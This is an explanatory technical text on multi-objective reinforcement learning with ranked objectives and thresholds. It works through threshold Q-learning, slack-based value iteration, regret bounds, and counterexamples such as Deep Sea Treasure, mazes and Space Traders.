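The ass can be at the left plate, at the right plate or in the middle, and each plate is full or empty, which makes 12 states. In each state, it can stay, move left or move right. If it stays at a full plate, it eats the food, and if it stays at an empty one, new food may appear there. The ass gets a food reward of 1 for each meal and a theft penalty of 1 for each stolen plate.

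The ass's problem is defined by the average amounts of food and theft per unit of time. Gabor and colleagues replace these averages with discounted sums and divide the required average amount of food by $1-\gamma$. If the ass needs one meal every ten steps and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the threshold on discounted food is $0.1/0.01 = 10$. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the best policies for the discounted problem are nearly the best for the original one.

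### What the general theorem assumes

Gabor and colleagues call their framework abstract dynamic programming, because the returns can be any objects with a total order, including vectors. Let $B$ be one round of dynamic programming, which gives each state the value of its best action. For a finite problem, their theorem makes these assumptions:

- Every bounded set of returns has a least upper bound, and a rising sequence of returns that converges never ends up below its first member.
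- Raising the values of states never lowers the value of an action, and small changes in state values cause only small changes in action values.
- For a fixed policy, one round of updating brings any two sets of values closer together by at least a constant factor. Such an update is a contraction.
- Repeating $B$ from any bounded starting values leads to the same limit, which is the only set of values that $B$ leaves unchanged.

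It follows that this limit is the optimal value function, and that an agent acts optimally by always taking the best action according to that function. Policy improvement also works. Replacing a policy's actions with ones that are better under the policy's own values produces a policy that is at least as good.

The condition on rising sequences is not trivial, because taking a limit can reverse a lexicographic ranking. The vectors $(1, 0), (\tfrac12, 0), (\tfrac13, 0), \ldots$ all rank above $(0, 1)$, but their limit $(0, 0)$ ranks below it. Only falling sequences cause this reversal, so the lexicographic order meets the condition.

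The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. It holds automatically for a single discounted reward because $B$ is then itself a contraction: the maximum of several numbers never changes by more than the numbers themselves do. A lexicographic maximum can. Suppose one of the robot's actions has a value of (0.96, 7) and another has (0.95, 14), so the maximum is (0.96, 7). If the reliability of the second action rises by 0.02, the maximum becomes (0.97, 14), and its second entry has changed by seven parcels. Gabor and colleagues point out that no norm (a standard way of measuring the length of vectors) gets rid of this problem.

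### One objective at a time

Gabor and colleagues therefore prove convergence for each objective in turn. The first objective doesn't depend on the others, so its values follow the ordinary one-reward update, which is a contraction and converges. The second objective depends on the first only through the set of actions that are best on the first. They argue that this set stops changing after enough rounds because there are finitely many actions. From then on, the second objective also follows an ordinary one-reward update over that set, so it converges too. The third objective then uses the actions that are best on the first two, and so on down the ranking.

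This argument has a gap when actions tie exactly. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and suppose action $b$ gives an immediate reward of 9 on the first objective and nothing afterwards. Action $a$ leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, so its value is also $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The second objective should therefore decide between them. But if the values start from zero, the estimate for $a$ approaches 9 and remains below it after any finite number of rounds, so the computed set of best actions always contains only $b$. If $a$ is better on the second objective, dynamic programming converges to the wrong answer. Treating actions as tied when their values differ by less than some small margin can avoid this.

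### Cutting off the value at every step

The ass's food has a threshold $\tau$, so the number that matters for a policy $\pi$ in state $s$ is $\min(\tau, V_1^\pi(s))$. To compute it by dynamic programming, Gabor and colleagues need an equation that links it to the same quantity in the next state. They get one by applying the cut-off at every step. In slightly simplified form, it is

$$\hat V^\pi(s) = \min\Big(\tau,\; R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\hat V^\pi(s')\Big), \qquad a = \pi(s).$$

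This $\hat V^\pi$ is only a lower bound on the expected return capped at the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and an action leads with equal probability to a state with a return of 2 or a state with a return of 0. The action's expected return is 1, so it meets the threshold. But the recursion caps the 2 at 1 before averaging and gives $(1+0)/2 = 0.5$. An agent using these values would prefer an action with a guaranteed return of 0.6, which doesn't meet the threshold.

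Discounting alone can have the same effect. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a threshold of 8, a state with a return of 10 counts as 8. One step earlier, the recursion gives $0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$, while the true return is 9.

Gabor and colleagues also restrict their derivation to nonnegative rewards. If the future return alone reaches the threshold, a positive reward now keeps the total at or above it, so capping the future return first doesn't affect the capped total. If the reward now is a penalty, capping first can make the total too low. With a threshold of 1, a penalty of 1 followed by a reward of 2 gives an undiscounted return of 1, but the recursion caps the 2 at 1 and arrives at 0.

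If the recursion gives a policy the value $\tau$, the policy does meet the threshold. But the recursion can wrongly fail a policy that meets it, so the agent may lose the best policy. The loss can be large when the objective is a probability, like the reliability of the robot's battery. Suppose the robot passes ten corners in a shift, with an unavoidable 0.001 risk of getting stranded at each. Its reliability is about 0.99, well above the threshold of 0.95. But the recursion gives 0.95 at the last corner, $0.999 \times 0.95 = 0.949$ at the one before, and 0.941 at the first. At the first nine corners, the robot therefore seems to miss the threshold and ignores the parcels.

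The paper as published in 1998 made a mistake in turning the constrained problem into an unconstrained one. Peter Geibel pointed this out and is thanked in a revised version from 2004.

### Winning at tic-tac-toe, and winning quickly

Gabor and colleagues tested ranked objectives on tic-tac-toe, where actions often tie exactly on the first objective, so no threshold is needed. The first objective was the result of the game, scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The second was to finish in as few steps as possible. The learner used adaptive real-time dynamic programming, in which an agent estimates the transition probabilities from its own games and updates the values of positions as it reaches them. The five opponents ranged from a perfect player to one that moved at random. A second learner used the same method with only the first objective.

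Afterwards they searched the game tree and counted the reachable endings in which the learner didn't lose. The learner with one objective avoided defeat in 73 to 76% of them, depending on the opponent. The learner with two objectives avoided defeat in 85% against the perfect player and 96 to 100% against the other four. Against those four it also won faster, in about 3.3 steps on average instead of 4.2.

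It is surprising that a second objective helped so much with the first, and Gabor and colleagues attribute this to exploration. Both learners always chose the move that looked best, without deliberately exploring others. But the second objective gave a penalty of 1 for every step, and its estimates started at zero, so untried moves looked quicker than familiar ones and the learner with two objectives tried more of them. When Gabor and colleagues gave the other learner a standard exploration strategy, such as an occasional random move, its results were comparable. The experiment shows that learning with ranked objectives works in a small game, but it gives little reason to think that ranking improves play.

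### Threshold Q-learning

The step from dynamic programming to Q-learning is short. The agent keeps a separate table of Q-values for each objective. In state $s$, it chooses an action as follows:

1. Start with the set $A_0(s)$ of all available actions.
2. Cut off the Q-values of the first objective at its threshold and keep the actions with the highest result. If some actions reach the threshold, all of those stay. If none does, only the best stays, along with any that tie with it. Call the remaining set $A_1(s)$.
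3. Filter $A_1(s)$ in the same way by the second objective to get $A_2(s)$, and continue through all the objectives except the last.
4. Take the remaining action with the highest Q-value on the last objective. Now and then, take a random action instead in order to explore.

After a step to state $s'$ with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the agent updates every table:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r_i + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_{i-1}(s')} Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a)\Big]$$

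The only difference from ordinary Q-learning is that the maximum is taken over only the actions that the higher-ranked objectives allow. Gabor and colleagues warn against taking it over all actions. The robot's parcel estimates would then include deliveries it will never make, because the battery objective rules out the actions they require.

In the version of Gabor and colleagues, the agent also caps the new estimate, $r_i$ plus the discounted maximum, at $\tau_i$ before using it, so it is too cautious in the same way as the recursion. The agent can instead learn the full expected returns and apply the threshold only when choosing an action. This removes the lower-bound error but introduces the opposite error, an overestimate. The Q-value of the battery is then computed as if the robot will behave as safely as possible from the next step on, when it will actually choose whichever acceptable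 action delivers the most parcels.

Suppose the robot can take a shortcut at each of ten corners, which saves time but strands it with a probability of 0.02, and that the robot is otherwise safe. The shortcut's battery value at every corner is 0.98, above the threshold of 0.95, because it is calculated as if the robot will drive safely afterwards. So the robot takes all ten shortcuts, and its reliability is $0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$. With a hundred such corners, it would be 0.13. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that policies chosen in this way can be arbitrarily bad, even where some other policy meets the threshold in every state. With a cut-off at every step, the shortcut's value at all but the last corner would be $0.98 \times 0.95 = 0.931$, and the robot would take only the last shortcut.

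Tercan and Prabhu describe threshold Q-learning as a heuristic without the guarantees of ordinary Q-learning. It also has trouble with rewards received along the way and with reaching goals. The filtering does not work with every related algorithm. Matthias Heger's Q-hat algorithm, which looks for the policy with the best worst case, starts with estimates that are too high and only lowers them. With ranked objectives, the agent may lower an estimate for the second objective while it still has the wrong set of best actions for the first. Gabor and colleagues note that the estimate can then fall below the true value and never rise again.

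### Slack at each step

Wray and colleagues use slack instead of a fixed threshold, and their lexicographic value iteration has a guarantee. It is a form of dynamic programming, so it needs the transition probabilities. The algorithm first computes the values of the top objective until they have converged. In each state it then keeps every action that is within a margin $\eta_1$ of the best:

$$A_1(s) = \big\{a : \max_{a'} Q_1(s,a') - Q_1(s,a) \le \eta_1\big\}.$$

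Next it computes the values of the second objective using only these actions, filters again with a margin $\eta_2$, and repeats this for each remaining objective. Each objective's values converge before the next computation starts, so each computation is an ordinary one with a fixed set of actions. A margin larger than the remaining numerical error also keeps the filter from discarding actions that are exactly tied for best.

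The margin $\eta_i$ applies to a single choice, but the designer cares about the total slack $\delta_i$ over the whole run. If the agent gives up at most $\eta_i$ at each step, and later steps count for less because of discounting, its total loss is at most

$$\eta_i + \gamma\eta_i + \gamma^2\eta_i + \dots = \frac{\eta_i}{1-\gamma}.$$

Setting $\eta_i = (1-\gamma)\,\delta_i$ therefore guarantees that the total loss stays within $\delta_i$ in every state.

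The drawback is that the margin for each choice becomes tiny. With a total slack of ten seconds of travel time and $\gamma = 0.99$, a car may give up only a tenth of a second per decision. It can't make a single detour of five seconds, even if it follows the fastest route for the rest of the trip. Similarly, the robot at its ten corners has a best reliability of 1, and a total slack of 0.04 divided evenly gives 0.004 per corner, so it could never take a shortcut. Yet two shortcuts would stay within the total slack, because they leave a reliability of 0.9604. The margin has to be small enough for an agent that gives it up in full at every step, so an agent that rarely gives up anything leaves most of the total slack unused.

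Tercan and Prabhu likewise find that slacks small enough for the guarantee are generally too small to express what users want. They report a 2015 finding by Luis Pineda and colleagues that a designer who ignores this limit on the slack loses the guarantee but may still get a useful algorithm. Wray and colleagues also say that the limit can be relaxed in practice. Joar Skalse and colleagues (2022) keep the slack very small, which in effect restricts their method to strict ranking.

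When the order of the objectives differs between groups of states, as with the alert and the tired driver, convergence requires an additional assumption, because a change in one group's values can disturb the other's. Wray and colleagues assume that the group with the largest remaining error converges first and then stays fixed. They suggest that this can happen in problems with a goal, where states far from the goal depend on states near it.

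### A car with ranked objectives

A table with one entry per state and action would be too large for city driving, where the state includes the positions and speeds of dozens of vehicles. Li and Czarnecki therefore used deep Q-networks, in which a neural network estimates the Q-values from a description of the state. They decided against cutting off the values at every step, partly because this works even worse with a network than with known transition probabilities. The network learns from single outcomes, so the agent cuts off each outcome before averaging. Even for an immediate reward that is 2 or 0 with equal probability, a threshold of 1 would give an estimate of 0.5, although the true average is 1.

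Estimation errors are another problem, because in a safe state the cut-off removes overestimates but leaves underestimates, so the errors don't cancel. Li and Czarnecki work out how large the error can be before a safe state's value drops below the threshold. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a threshold of −0.2, the limit is about 0.002, which is very little for a neural network. They also consider a fixed threshold risky given how inaccurate learned Q-values usually are in practice.

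Their agent instead learns the full expected returns and accepts every action within a fixed slack of the best one, as lexicographic value iteration does, but without knowing the transition probabilities. They set the slack at 0.2 during training and adjusted the slack for safety by hand before testing. By the same calculation as before, a slack of 0.2 per step guarantees only that the total loss is at most 20 if the discount factor is 0.99. The penalty for a collision is 1, so this guarantee would have no practical use.

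They trained the car in a traffic simulator, at a crossing of a major and a minor road with random traffic. It had nine actions, such as braking gently or changing to the left lane, and took account of up to 32 other vehicles. There were four objectives, in this order:

1. Make no impossible lane changes. A hand-written rule handled this.
2. Avoid collisions. The car learned this from a reward of −1 for a crash, or for being less than three seconds from one with the time still shrinking.
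3. Obey the traffic rules, meaning to yield when required and to turn from the correct lane. It learned this too.
4. Drive fast and comfortably, again by a hand-written rule.

The ranking also helped with exploration. At each step, the agent could explore for one objective by choosing randomly among the actions that the higher-ranked objectives allowed. This let it try different behaviour at the crossing without crashing on the way there.

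Li and Czarnecki compared this car with one that learned from a weighted sum of the rewards. In a third version, the safety part learned separate Q-values for each nearby vehicle and used the lowest of them for each action. They report these rates of violation over 1,000 random episodes:

| Agent | Collisions | Failures to yield | Turning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
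| Ranked objectives | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ranked, with separate values for each vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The first two agents trained for 30 hours and the third for 18. The third also drove on a ring road it had not trained on, with collisions in 3.5% of episodes. At one stage of training, the agent with the weighted sum had fewer collisions, but only because it stopped in the middle of the road until all the traffic had gone.

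The ranking probably doesn't account for all of the improvement. The ranked agents had hand-written rules for two of the four objectives, while the other agent learned from one combined reward. Li and Czarnecki tried several sets of weights without finding a clearly better one, but they concede that a good set might exist. The separate Q-values, which have nothing to do with ranking, also cut collisions from 10.9% to 3.6% and the number of training steps from 3 million to 500,000. Even 3.6%, or one episode in 28, is far too many collisions for a real car.

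### How fast an agent can learn

Convergence proofs don't tell a designer how many mistakes the agent will make on the way. Researchers measure this by regret, the total amount by which the agent falls short of the best policy while it learns. With ranked objectives there is one regret for each. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy in the lexicographic order and the agent follows $\pi_k$ in episode $k$ from starting state $s_k$, its regret on objective $i$ after $K$ episodes is

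$$\text{Regret}_i(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(V_i^{\pi^*}(s_k) - V_i^{\pi_k}(s_k)\big).$$

Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, proved what they describe as the first regret bound for reinforcement learning with several objectives. It applies to strict ranking without thresholds. With high probability and up to logarithmic factors, the regret on objective $i$ is at most of the order of

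$$\big(1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{i-1}\big)\, d\, H^2 \sqrt{K},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. Since the total grows only with the square root of $K$, the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero, and it takes four times as many episodes to halve it. For the top objective the factor in brackets is 1, so adding further objectives costs it nothing.

In the assumed model of the environment, each pair of state and action has $d$ known features, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of these features. Every finite problem fits this model if each pair gets its own feature, but then the bound is weak. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, $d$ is 400 and $dH^2$ is 160,000. The total reward in an episode is at most 20, so even ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on average regret doesn't fall below the largest possible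 regret until about 64 million episodes have passed. If the linear model is wrong by an amount $\varepsilon$, the bound gains a term proportional to $K$, and the average regret may never reach zero.

$\lambda$ measures how much the objectives conflict. Xue and colleagues assume that, compared with the best action, any other action gains on a lower objective at most $\lambda$ times what it loses on some higher one. In the robot example, suppose A, B and C are single actions and A is the best under strict ranking. Compared with A, B gains one parcel for a loss of 0.03 in reliability, a ratio of 33.3, and C gains eight for a loss of 0.19, a ratio of 42.1. So $\lambda$ must be at least 42.1.

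The algorithm needs $\lambda$ to discard actions safely. In an example from the paper, three actions have values of (5, 5, 5), (1, 5, 5) and (4, 10, 1), and the first action is the best. While the estimates are still rough, the agent can rule out the second action on the first objective, but it can't yet tell 4 from 5, so it keeps the third. On the second objective, the third action's 10 is far above the first action's 5, so the agent would discard the best action. Xue and colleagues prevent this by widening the tolerance for each lower objective, by a factor of $2 + 4\lambda$ for the second. Here $\lambda$ is 5 and the factor is 22, so the agent keeps the best action until it has explored enough to reject the third action on the first objective.

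Similar results exist for bandits, problems without states where an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, with unknown average rewards. *Beyond the Lower Bound* (Xue, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives two algorithms that discard arms. The first deals with the objectives in order, and the designer must supply the number of arms tied for best at each stage. The second uses all the objectives in every round and needs $\lambda$ instead. With $N$ arms, its regret after $t$ rounds is of the order of $\sqrt{Nt}$ times the same factor in $\lambda$. An earlier algorithm by Alihan Hüyük and Cem Tekin had a regret bound that grows as $t^{2/3}$, which is 10,000 after a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{t}$.

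The second algorithm can find the best arm faster than is possible with the top objective alone. If another arm is nearly equal to the best arm on the top objective, the best arm can't be much worse on the second, because $\lambda$ limits how much the other arm could gain there. The algorithm can therefore rule out an arm early if it falls far short on the second objective. In simulations with up to 30 arms, this algorithm consistently needed fewer samples than its competitors. However, the simulated arms differed twice as much on the lower objectives as on the top one, which favours a method that uses the lower objectives.

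Other results extend the square-root bound to structured arms. Xue, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Trade-offs*, obtain regret of about $d\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds when each arm is a list of $d$ numbers and the expected rewards are linear in them. Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits*, study arms that are matrices, which suit choices of pairs, such as a flight and a hotel. If the unknown $d_1$ by $d_2$ matrix of weights has a low rank $r$, the regret depends on $(d_1+d_2)\,r$ instead of $d_1 d_2$. For a 100 by 100 matrix with rank 3, this is 600 instead of 10,000. Their result requires six assumptions, including bounded noise, a suitable distribution for initial exploration and the same limit on trade-offs.

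That limit on trade-offs is a strong assumption. With two objectives and a finite list of arms, a weighted sum selects the right arm whenever the weight on the top objective exceeds $\lambda$. A designer who knows $\lambda$ therefore knows a weight that works, and ranking was supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary. The 2026 paper includes a weighted version as a baseline, and the ranked algorithm has a better regret bound and needs less computation than this baseline. For some infinite sets of options, no such $\lambda$ exists. If the Pareto front is a smooth curve that levels off towards the best value of the top objective, an agent near that end can make a gain on the second objective that is arbitrarily large relative to its loss on the first. Xue, Bu and colleagues leave open whether comparable bounds are possible without the assumption.

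## Where threshold Q-learning fails

Threshold Q-learning chooses actions by comparing the rewards the agent can expect from its current state onwards. But the designer's threshold applies to a whole episode or to an average over many episodes. Whether the agent meets it therefore also depends on the reward already received, and sometimes on the results of other episodes, in which chance led the agent to different states. The current state usually doesn't include this information.

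With a single reward, what an agent has already collected doesn't affect which action is best, because adding the same past reward to two actions can't change which is better. This is no longer true when values are cut off at a threshold. Suppose an agent needs 10 units of its first objective. Going left will bring 4 more units of the first objective and 5 of the second, while going right will bring 12 and 1. An agent that has nothing so far should go right, since only that reaches 10. An agent that already has 6 units of the first objective should go left, because both actions now reach 10 and left brings more of the second. The state may be identical in the two cases, so a policy that depends only on the state can't be right in both. The Bellman equation no longer holds, because it assumes that the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there.

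Li and Czarnecki call the algorithm's thresholds local because the agent applies them to the action values in every state. However, a designer usually means a threshold to be a level measured from the start of the task.

### Rewards received along the way

The algorithm is at its best on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem. A submarine moves around a grid, and the episode ends when it reaches one of ten treasures on the seabed. The more valuable treasures are further away. The nearest is worth 1 and takes one move to reach, and the furthest is worth 124 and takes 19. The two objectives are to maximize the value of the treasure and to minimize the time taken, with a penalty of 1 for each move.

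The Pareto front is concave between its two ends, so a weighted sum only ever selects the nearest or the furthest treasure. It selects the nearest when each move is weighted as a loss of more than about 6.8 units of treasure, and the furthest when the loss is smaller. Threshold Q-learning finds an intermediate treasure, worth 50 and 14 moves away, if treasure ranks first with a threshold of 50. Other thresholds lead to the other treasures. Peter Vamplew and colleagues compared the two methods in 2011. According to Tercan and Prabhu's summary of the results, threshold Q-learning did much better when the front was concave throughout or when most of the solutions lay in its concave parts, while linear weights did better when some rewards came before the end of the episode.

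The submarine collects treasure only on its last move, so until then the treasure still to come equals the total. Time adds up with every move, so after the first move the time remaining is less than the total. Suppose the designer ranks time first and wants the best treasure within 14 moves. After ten moves towards the furthest treasure, the submarine needs nine more, and threshold Q-learning compares only those nine with the limit. The limit also seems easy to meet at the start, because there is always some treasure nearby. The submarine therefore goes for the furthest treasure, worth 124, and takes 19 moves.

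Part of this error comes from the assumption, described earlier, that the agent will play safe from the next step on, but ignoring the past is enough to cause errors by itself. For example, a driver with a toll budget of 10 dollars has to pay 6 on the first stretch, then choose between a scenic road for 6 dollars and a dull one for free. Both roads cost less than 10 from that point, so a driver who ignores the first toll takes the scenic one and spends 12 in total. The opposite error occurs when an agent has already collected the 10 units it needs and can collect at most 3 more. All its values are now below 10, so it treats the threshold as unmet and keeps collecting at the expense of the next objective.

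For the method to apply, Dornheim requires that the task end after a limited time and that the objectives with thresholds give rewards only in terminal states. The robot's battery reward meets these conditions. However, the method fails on some problems that meet them.

### A goal the agent never has to reach

Tercan and Prabhu classify objectives by when the reward arrives and by whether they push the agent to finish. An endpoint objective gives rewards only in terminal states, and a path objective gives at least some of them earlier. An objective is terminating if an episode that never ends scores lower on it than one that does. The known results depend on the combination:

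| Objective with a threshold | Last objective | Threshold Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Terminating | Worked in Deep Sea Treasure |
| Endpoint, not terminating | Speed and comfort | Worked for Li and Czarnecki's car |
| Path | Any | Failed in the tests of 2011 |
| Endpoint and terminating | Not terminating | Fails in a small maze |

The successes are single cases, and Tercan and Prabhu don't claim the method works for every problem of those kinds. In another of their tests, an agent looked for one fruit among the 32 leaves of a tree, where the fruits differed in six nutrients. Threshold Q-learning failed to find the right fruit, even though all the rewards came at the end.

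The main counterexample is a maze. The agent starts at the bottom, and the goal is two squares above it with a bad tile in between. The straight route takes two moves, and the detour around the tile takes four. The first objective is to reach the goal, with a reward of, say, 1 on arrival and 0 before that. The second is to avoid bad tiles. The agent should take the detour, since it gains nothing by arriving sooner.

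With $\gamma = 0.9$, stepping into the goal has a value of 1, and earlier moves have lower values because they are further from the reward. At the start, the straight route is worth 0.9 and the detour $0.9^3 = 0.729$. If the threshold is 1, only the last step meets it, so everywhere else the agent ignores the second objective and takes the quickest route, straight over the bad tile.

Lowering the threshold to 0.729 makes the detour acceptable but can leave the agent stuck beside the goal. In the square next to it, stepping into the goal is worth 1. Bumping into the outer wall, which leaves the agent where it is, is worth 0.9, because the agent could still step into the goal afterwards. Both actions pass and neither touches a bad tile, so the agent may bump into the wall for ever. A threshold above 0.9 would prevent this, but it would also rule out the detour, which is worth only 0.729. Without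 discounting, every action in every square is worth 1, so all actions pass and the agent may never reach the goal, wherever it starts.

Slack has the same problem. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the slack must be at least 0.171 to allow the detour but below 0.1 to rule out the wall. Tercan and Prabhu show that both conditions can hold only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.62, while designers normally set it close to 1. Replacing the reward for arriving with a penalty for every move doesn't help either. Deep Sea Treasure avoids these problems because its second objective penalises every move, so the submarine reduces its total penalty by finishing sooner.

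Threshold Q-learning can also fail in a longer maze, even when the second objective gives the agent a reason to finish. The straight route takes ten moves and crosses four rows of bad tiles. Tiles in the first and last rows carry a penalty of 5 each, tiles in the two middle rows carry a penalty of 4, and going around any row takes two extra moves. If the designer allows 14 moves, the best policy is to go around the first and last rows and cross the middle ones. But any threshold low enough to permit a detour at the first row also permits one at every later row, because values rise as the agent gets closer to the goal. The agent therefore goes around all four rows and takes 18 moves. Slack leads to the same failure. A detour at the last row lowers the value by 0.171, while a detour at the row before lowers it by only 0.139, because the loss is further in the future. Any slack large enough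 to permit the last detour therefore permits the earlier ones too.

Tercan and Prabhu also tried to repair the algorithm. One attempt updated the estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, as the SARSA algorithm does, instead of the best one. It failed because the policy kept oscillating. A more successful repair updates the goal objective using the acceptable action that is best on the second objective, so the estimates no longer depend on a step into the goal that the agent may never take. According to Tercan and Prabhu, this solves the failure to reach the goal but makes the estimates unstable. Beside the goal, they can cycle. The value of bumping into the wall passes the threshold, so the agent may keep doing it. Each update then multiplies that value by 0.9, until it no longer passes. The agent steps into the goal instead, the value of bumping into the wall climbs back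 to 0.9, and the cycle begins again. A margin around the threshold can keep the policy steady, but the policy's quality then depends on the initial estimates. The repair also doesn't help the agent choose the right detours in the longer maze.

### A threshold on the average or on every episode

So far nothing in these examples has been random. In a random world a threshold can mean two different things, because it may apply to the average over many episodes or to each episode separately. Suppose a trip costs either nothing or 20 dollars in tolls, with equal probability. It meets a budget of 10 dollars on average, but half the time it breaks a budget of 10 dollars per trip. If $R_1$ is the return of one episode on the objective with the threshold, the agent can try to maximise either

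$$\min\big(\tau,\ \mathbb{E}[R_1]\big) \quad\text{or}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\min(\tau, R_1)\big].$$

Researchers call the left-hand quantity the scalarised expected return and the right-hand one the expected scalarised return. In the toll example, with costs as negative rewards and $\tau = -10$, the scalarised expected return is −10, which meets the threshold, but the expected scalarised return is −15, which does not. The two are always equal for a weighted sum of the objectives, so it makes no difference which one is used.

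Whether to judge a policy by the outcome of a single run or by its average over many runs depends on the use. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a patient, who cares about the outcome of their own treatment, and a commuter, who wants a short journey on average and can put up with a rare bad day. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (2021) contrasts a search for a neural network design, which is run once, with traffic signals, which have to work well day after day. The robot's 0.95 only makes sense as an average, since in any one shift the battery either lasts or it doesn't.

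To meet a threshold on each episode, an agent only needs to track what has happened in its current episode, which it can do in principle. A threshold on the average across episodes also requires information about the episodes that went differently, which the agent can't observe from within the current one.

### Space Traders

*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (the 2020 paper that first reported this problem) uses a task with only two decisions. In the task, called Space Traders, a ship carries goods from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. For each flight it can take an indirect route, take a direct route or teleport. A failed flight ends the episode. The first objective gives 1 for a completed round trip and 0 otherwise, and the second is to take as little time as possible. These are the probabilities of success and the average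 times:

| Choice | Outward flight | Return flight |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 1.00, time 12 | 1.00, time 10 |
| Direct | 0.90, time 5.5 | 0.90, time 7.9 |
| Teleport | 0.85, time 0 | 0.85, time 0 |

The ship should complete at least 88% of its trips and otherwise be as quick as possible. Three of the nine deterministic policies are reliable enough. Flying indirectly both ways always succeeds and takes 22 units of time. Flying out indirectly and back directly succeeds 90% of the time and takes 19.9. The best policy is to fly out directly and back indirectly, which also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 14.5, because the ship makes the return flight in only nine cases out of ten.

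The agent doesn't find the best policy. At planet B, the direct flight home succeeds 90% of the time, which is above the 88% threshold, and is quicker than the indirect one, so the agent chooses that flight however it reached B. With a direct flight home, flying out directly gives a success rate of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ and teleporting gives 0.765, so only the indirect outward flight meets the threshold. The agent therefore flies out indirectly and back directly. The best policy Pareto-dominates this one, which is no more reliable and takes 5.4 units longer.

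At B, the agent considers only the ships that arrived. After a direct outward flight, one ship in ten is missing, so the return flight must succeed with probability $0.88/0.9 \approx 0.978$ for the overall success rate to reach 0.88. After an indirect outward flight, 0.88 is enough. The requirement at B therefore depends on the choice at A. Recording the reward so far doesn't help, because every ship that reaches B has received 0 on the first objective, whichever route it took. Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati identified the same difficulty for planning algorithms in 2007.

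This calculation assumes that the agent updates its estimates for A using the flight it will actually choose at B. The form of threshold Q-learning in the previous section uses the safest return flight instead, so it would estimate the direct outward flight's reliability at 0.9. The agent would then fly directly both ways and complete only 81% of its trips.

### Noise close to the threshold

Ding and colleagues trained an agent on Space Traders 20 times, for 20,000 episodes each. Thirteen runs ended with the policy just described (out indirectly, back directly), four with indirect flights both ways, and two with an indirect flight out and a teleport back, which succeeds only 85% of the time. One run ended with the best policy. When they gradually reduced the step size $\alpha$ to zero so that the estimates could settle, all 20 runs ended with the inferior policy, so the single success was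 probably an accident.

The estimates were noisy because the step size stayed at 0.01. At that setting, the running estimate of a 90% success rate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.02, which is the gap between 0.90 and the threshold. Confusing two actions of nearly equal value does little harm when there is a single reward, but with a threshold, a small error can change whether an action counts as acceptable, and the actions on either side may have very different rewards. In one run where the agent chose between complete policies, a streak of lucky successes made flying directly both ways seem the best policy for a while, although its true success rate is 0.81. Ding and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with neural networks, whose approximations add further errors.

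*Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024, revised April 2026) describes two further problems, value function interference and sensitivity to overestimation. Interference can arise when two actions are equally good by the designer's ranking but have different values. Suppose the delivery robot, with its threshold of 0.95, reaches a corner where one action has values of (0.95, 7) and another has (1.00, 7). The actions tie, so the robot sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, and the reliability it learns for this corner drifts towards 0.975. If getting there involves a 3% risk, the estimate one step earlier is $0.97 \times 0.975 \approx 0.946$, which is below the threshold. Always taking the safer action would have given 0.97, which is above it. Overestimation matters because an agent that picks the highest of several noisy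 estimates tends to pick one that is too high, and one such error can lift an unsafe action's estimate over the threshold.

### Adding the reward so far to the state

If the agent makes mistakes because it ignores the past, the obvious remedy is state augmentation, which here means adding a running total to the state. Tercan and Prabhu illustrate it with a driver who crosses the country on toll highways. The driver's company refunds tolls up to a fixed budget, so there is no reason to spend less than that, and each possible destination $s$ gives some pleasure $p(s)$. The state now consists of the city and the money left, $c$, and every toll reduces $c$. The agent receives one reward, on arrival:

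$$\hat R = \begin{cases} p(s) & \text{if } c \ge 0,\\ \lambda c & \text{if } c < 0,\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number. As long as all the pleasures are positive, every trip within the budget ranks above every trip that exceeds it, and trips over the budget rank by how much they overspend. This is the thresholded order, and because there is only one reward, the convergence proofs for ordinary Q-learning apply again. The driver who paid 6 dollars on the first stretch now has 4 left, can't afford the scenic road and takes the free one.

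Tracking the running total of spending makes the state space much larger. With 100 cities and any whole number of dollars up to 1,000, the agent has about 100,000 states to learn instead of 100. Exploration also becomes harder. Until the agent discovers how to stay within the budget, every arrival brings a penalty, so it may learn to avoid arriving. If the driver also enjoys the cities along the way, the designer has to add a second running total or penalize overspending by subtracting a large constant from the reward. With several ranked thresholds, the agent must also find out how many it can meet together. It can add them one at a time or use a binary search, but Tercan and Prabhu point out that an impossible combination is hard to distinguish from one that just takes long to learn.

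The proof compares single trips, so it doesn't fully apply to random tolls. When tolls are random, the agent maximises the average reward, which lets pleasure compensate for a risk of overspending. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, and one route gives a pleasure of 20 but overspends by 5 dollars one time in ten. Its average reward is $0.9 \times 20 - 0.1 \times 5 = 17.5$, which is higher than that of a safe route with a pleasure of 15. A large enough $\lambda$ would reverse this, but the designer would then be choosing a weight again.

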